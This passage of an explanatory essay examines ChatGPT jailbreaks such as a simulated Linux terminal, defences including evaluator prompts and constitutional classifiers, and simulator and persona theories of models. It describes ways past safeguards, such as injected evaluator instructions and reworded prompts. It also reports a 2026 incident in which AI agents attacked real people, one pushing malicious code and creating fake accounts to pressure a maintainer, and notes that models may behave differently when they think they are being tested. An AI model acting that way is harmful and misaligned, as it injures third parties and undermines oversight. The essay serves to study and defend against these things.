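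The rejection is weak evidence that the prompt was dangerous, because the evaluator also rejected harmless prompts. It rejected all four that one reader tried, including a request for birthday ideas for a ten-year-old and one for *Beowulf* in the form of a television theme song. Another reader replaced Yudkowsky with an unnamed AI researcher in the evaluator's instructions and dropped the request for an explanation. That version still rejected the malicious examples but accepted the harmless prompts the reader tried.

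Other readers got harmful prompts past the evaluator, often by adding text that it treated as part of its own instructions. Aligned AI had estimated a 95% chance that someone would break the exact method within a week. One commenter thought that checking every prompt this way might double the cost of running ChatGPT.

OpenAI's November 2023 update had a much larger effect. Shen and colleagues tried the same jailbreaks on successive versions of GPT-3.5. Between the June and November versions, the average attack success rate for the large groups fell from 67.1% to 10.3%, and the rate for the best prompt fell from 99.7% to 47.7%. Without a jailbreak, both versions answered about 41% of the questions, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter about the questions themselves.

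The new version apparently recognized the jailbreak prompts. It refused to answer even a harmless question such as 1 + 1 when the researchers put it after one of the blocked prompts. They suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. Small changes in wording weakened the safeguard and raised the best prompt's success rate to as much as 85.7%.

A safeguard that blocks prompts because they resemble jailbreaks may also block harmless role play. Shen and colleagues found that many ordinary prompts resembled jailbreaks because both asked ChatGPT to play a character.

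The alternative is to check what the prompt asks for and what the model writes. Shen and colleagues tested three early filters of this kind on GPT-3.5, and the best, OpenAI's moderation tool, lowered the average attack success rate by only 9.1 percentage points.

Anthropic has since built much stronger classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how researchers trained them from a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. One version covers dangerous questions about chemistry. Checking the output is a natural defence against a simulated terminal, because a dangerous answer is still dangerous inside a code block, while a file of jokes is harmless and can be allowed. This works only if the classifier can interpret what the model writes. Wei and colleagues had warned that a filter unable to read Base64 would miss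 a harmful reply written in it, and argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the system reduced the jailbreak success rate to 4.4% in automated tests. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Running the model with the system took 23.7% more computing. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, people found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden questions.

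Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the next version needs much less computation, adding only about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes its two stages. A linear probe, which is a simple test of the model's internal values, runs during every exchange, and a second classifier, trained from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, provides a further check. In ordinary use the system refuses 0.05% of queries. Testers found no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

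## What the episode showed about models as simulators

A classifier can check a reply without settling whether it should read as an assistant's or a terminal's, but that doesn't explain why one program could write as both. The pseudonymous researcher Janus had published an explanation in *Simulators* in September 2022, three months before Degrave's post. Janus describes a language model as a simulator, which can generate many different characters and things, called simulacra, without being any of them.

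### The model and what it writes

Janus compared models like GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rock and a student taking an exam, and they are not at fault when the student fails. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 may reflect only the character that the prompt set up, and another prompt may produce a character who answers correctly.

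Janus also denies that there is an agent playing the roles. If GPT-3 were an agent that cared about predicting text, it should try to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict. Its training gave it no reason to do that, since it learned from existing text and nobody scored it on the effects of its own output. This argument is weaker for ChatGPT, because OpenAI scored replies it had written and adjusted it to produce more of the kind that scored well.

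Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots. A developer gives the model a description of a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as that character would. The user's messages can then add to the description or override it. They compare the model to an improvising actor because it narrows the range of possible characters as the conversation goes on but never commits to one. They too were writing mainly about base models, which are trained only to predict text, and they admit that further training may blur the line between the simulator and the characters it simulates.

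Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model trained on all sorts of human writing can produce unpleasant characters without having an agenda of its own, so a jailbroken chatbot's threats and insults don't reveal its real personality. Degrave's terminal illustrates this more easily than a character like DAN does, because a terminal has no wishes or personality and hardly anyone would mistake it for ChatGPT's true self.

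ChatGPT simulated the state of a Linux system as well as the style of its output. The lack of conversational remarks proves little by itself, because Degrave had banned explanations and Radford Neal had asked for no commentary. The details that neither of them requested are better evidence. When Neal switched to an administrator's account, the prompt at the start of each line changed to end in `#`, as it does on Linux. When he switched to an ordinary user called freddy, the ending changed to `$`, and the next file he created belonged to freddy.

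The nested Assistant also fits the simulator view. The model only needed to know how an assistant of that name writes, and it could put that character on an imaginary web page as easily as a detective in a story. However, the outer Assistant appears by default in every conversation because of OpenAI's training, while the inner one appeared only after Degrave had built a setting for it.

### How a transcript changes the odds

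Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the idea of many characters into mathematical form. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good parts give to it, and α is the weight of the bad part before the model has read any prompt. Safety training should make α small. A prompt s then changes the odds between the two parts, by Bayes' rule:

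new odds = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

If the bad part is likelier to produce the prompt than the good part is, reading the prompt shifts weight towards the bad part.

The same arithmetic works for "terminal" and "assistant". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of "terminal" over "assistant" start at 1 to 1,000, and each line of the transcript is ten times as likely under "terminal" as under "assistant". The odds are 1 to 100 after one line, 1 to 10 after two, and 1 to 1 after three. After six lines they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of "terminal".

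If an apology then appears, and apologies are a thousand times more likely under "assistant", the odds return to even. Degrave's ban on explanations may therefore have also helped by keeping such sentences out of the transcript. LangChain's re-run may have remained a terminal after the instructions dropped out of the context because the two remaining exchanges were themselves evidence for "terminal". In a real transcript the lines aren't independent, though, so a tenth directory listing would shift the odds much less than the first.

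Wolf and colleagues proved that if α is above zero, some prompt can bring the model's behaviour as close as one likes to that of the bad part. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here ε is the remaining gap between the two behaviours, and β is the minimum average evidence that each new sentence from the bad part provides for telling the parts apart. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, safety training that makes the bad part a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences, which is fewer than two if β is 5.

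Anyone can divide a model's probabilities into two parts, so the mixture formula alone proves nothing. The proof also assumes that the parts stay distinguishable however long the text gets, and that the bad part keeps producing bad behavior whatever text comes before. The second assumption excludes a bad part that switches to good behavior after three sentences.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta with safety training. They could not extract the model's bad part, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and fed the copy's sentences to the original. They estimated that about three sentences would make the original behave like the copy, and it did start to do so at around that length. A standard prompt telling the model to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

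The estimates are much more extreme than the round numbers in the illustration. Across two behaviours, the estimated α was between roughly 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion, and a typical sentence favoured the bad part by a factor of at least 150. But these figures apply to the copy, which may differ from whatever bad part the original contains.

The theorem fits a long terminal session better than it fits Degrave's first message. Wolf and colleagues' prompts are samples of the behaviour they produce, whereas Degrave's was a request in ordinary English. ChatGPT answered it with a directory name before the context contained any terminal output, so its training to follow instructions is the more natural explanation for that reply.

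### Who obeyed the curly brackets?

The illustration leaves out a third possibility, an assistant playing a terminal. Terminal output can't distinguish this from a plain terminal, because both make the same lines likely. Degrave's curly brackets can, because a real Linux machine would answer an English sentence in curly brackets with an error message, but the simulated one did what the sentence asked. So the user could still give instructions from outside the fiction, and the terminal had not simply replaced the assistant.

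In LangChain's re-run, the brackets still worked without their explanation, perhaps because the description of a helpful assistant was still in the context.

A defender of the simulator view can fairly reply that an assistant playing a terminal is just a more complicated simulacrum, but a view this flexible predicts very little. The defender must also give up the idea that Degrave had switched the assistant off. If the assistant was still there, it may still have been able to refuse requests.

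Neal's session shows how hard it is to recognize a refusal inside a terminal. ChatGPT answered "Permission denied" when he tried to read two harmless system files, although he was logged in as the administrator, who can read both on a normal machine. This could have been a refusal, but it was more likely a mistake, because ChatGPT later printed a line from the file that lists the machine's user accounts, which sounds more sensitive.

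### Looking for the assistant inside the model

*The persona selection model*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, collects much of the later, more direct research on what training does to the assistant. It proposes that a model learns a wide range of characters, or personas, from ordinary text, and that later training makes one of them, the Assistant, more likely. This is close to Wolf and colleagues' account, except that the evidence for a persona comes from training examples as well as the prompt.

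The theory explains some odd results. When Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. When they trained a model to write insecure code, it later generated text expressing a desire to harm people. In both cases, the training seems to have changed the model's estimate of what kind of character was writing.

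Some of the evidence comes from inside the models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a model's network that control character traits. According to *The persona selection model*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found such patterns for traits including "evil" and sycophancy. Strengthening a pattern made the model show the trait, and both prompts and training could move a model along the same pattern. A prompt that sets up a role and training that changes a character may therefore work partly through the same mechanisms.

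Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that they call the Assistant Axis. The Assistant sits at one extreme, close to helpful professionals. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from that extreme, the model seemed to stop identifying as an AI assistant. They found the same axis in the base models, before any assistant training. This supports the idea that training selects the Assistant from characters the model can already produce, although an ordinary role would not sit at the extreme.

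The clearest evidence that the Assistant is more than just another role the model can simulate comes from a coin-flip test. Anthropic's researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and ask for a solution to a probability puzzle if it lands heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

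A neutral simulator would have treated the coin as fair. The Assistant's preferences seem to have affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing, and they might affect a simulated terminal in the same way. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening lines of a document about making a biological weapon, with no conversation around them, and the model always changed the subject. Sonnet 4.5 is a much later model than Degrave's ChatGPT, but the result shows that a developer can train a model to refuse even when the text involves no assistant.

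*The persona selection model* compares two extreme views of what lies behind the Assistant. In the first, the model is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In the second, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. Training might add a content filter to the operating system without giving it goals, which would explain the biological-weapon result. The researchers don't think the evidence settles which view is right.

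A model sometimes stops responding as the Assistant even when no one is trying to make it. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of code. It had apparently treated the message as a placeholder in a program, where such brackets often mark where text will be inserted. Degrave had used curly brackets for the opposite purpose, to reach the assistant from inside the simulated machine.

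None of these experiments involved a simulated Linux terminal. Measuring a model's position on the Assistant Axis while it writes terminal output would be a good way to test whether an assistant is still playing the part of the terminal.

### A convincing terminal without a machine

A model can simulate something without containing a small working copy of it. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user has the chatbot generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had not chosen an object at the start.

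ChatGPT listed 56 programs in the `/bin` directory of Neal's imaginary disk. When he later had it count the directory's contents, it reported 179 lines and 1,378 words, although each program's name is a single word. Each answer looks like something a Linux machine might print, but they can't both describe the same directory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that predicting text is a different task from imitating whatever produced it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The author could easily write the list by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that reads the number first has to factor it to predict the primes, which can be extremely hard. So a good predictor may need abilities that the thing it predicts lacks, and may work very differently.

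Defenders of *Simulators* answer that the simulation consists of the text, and that the model supplies the rule for continuing it. On this reading, Janus never claimed that the model contained a Linux machine. This version of the view is more defensible, and it is enough to explain Degrave's session. It also means that realistic output is evidence of what the model has learned about terminal sessions, but little evidence of how it produces them.

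In 2024 the company Nous Research released WorldSim, which simulated an imaginary program instead of a real machine. Its prompt made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus act as the command line of a "world simulator". Users could type a command to create a universe, and the model would describe the result. Because no such program exists, Claude could not have been repeating its output from memory. It combined the format of a terminal with whatever the user wanted to imagine. The evidence is mostly transcripts that enthusiasts chose to share, which show what the model could do but not how often it did it.

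Claude 3.5 Sonnet later wrote, in an online comment posted under human supervision, that pretending to display an existing file let it get around some of its training. The comment includes no measurements, and a model's account of escaping its usual character could easily be more role play.

### When the target is real

ChatGPT could only write text in Degrave's session. Shanahan and colleagues warn that it is little reassurance that a model is only playing a role once it can send email or use a bank account, because it can still cause someone to lose real money.

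In July 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing attacked real people and organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* attributes 17 of the 19 attacks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In August, AISI was unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

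If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should have lowered the attack rate. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall. When AISI asked the model about the attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

This counts against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because the model may not have believed AISI's statement that the target was real. The replays were themselves tests, and a test can easily include a false statement of that kind. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation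 they took to be real.
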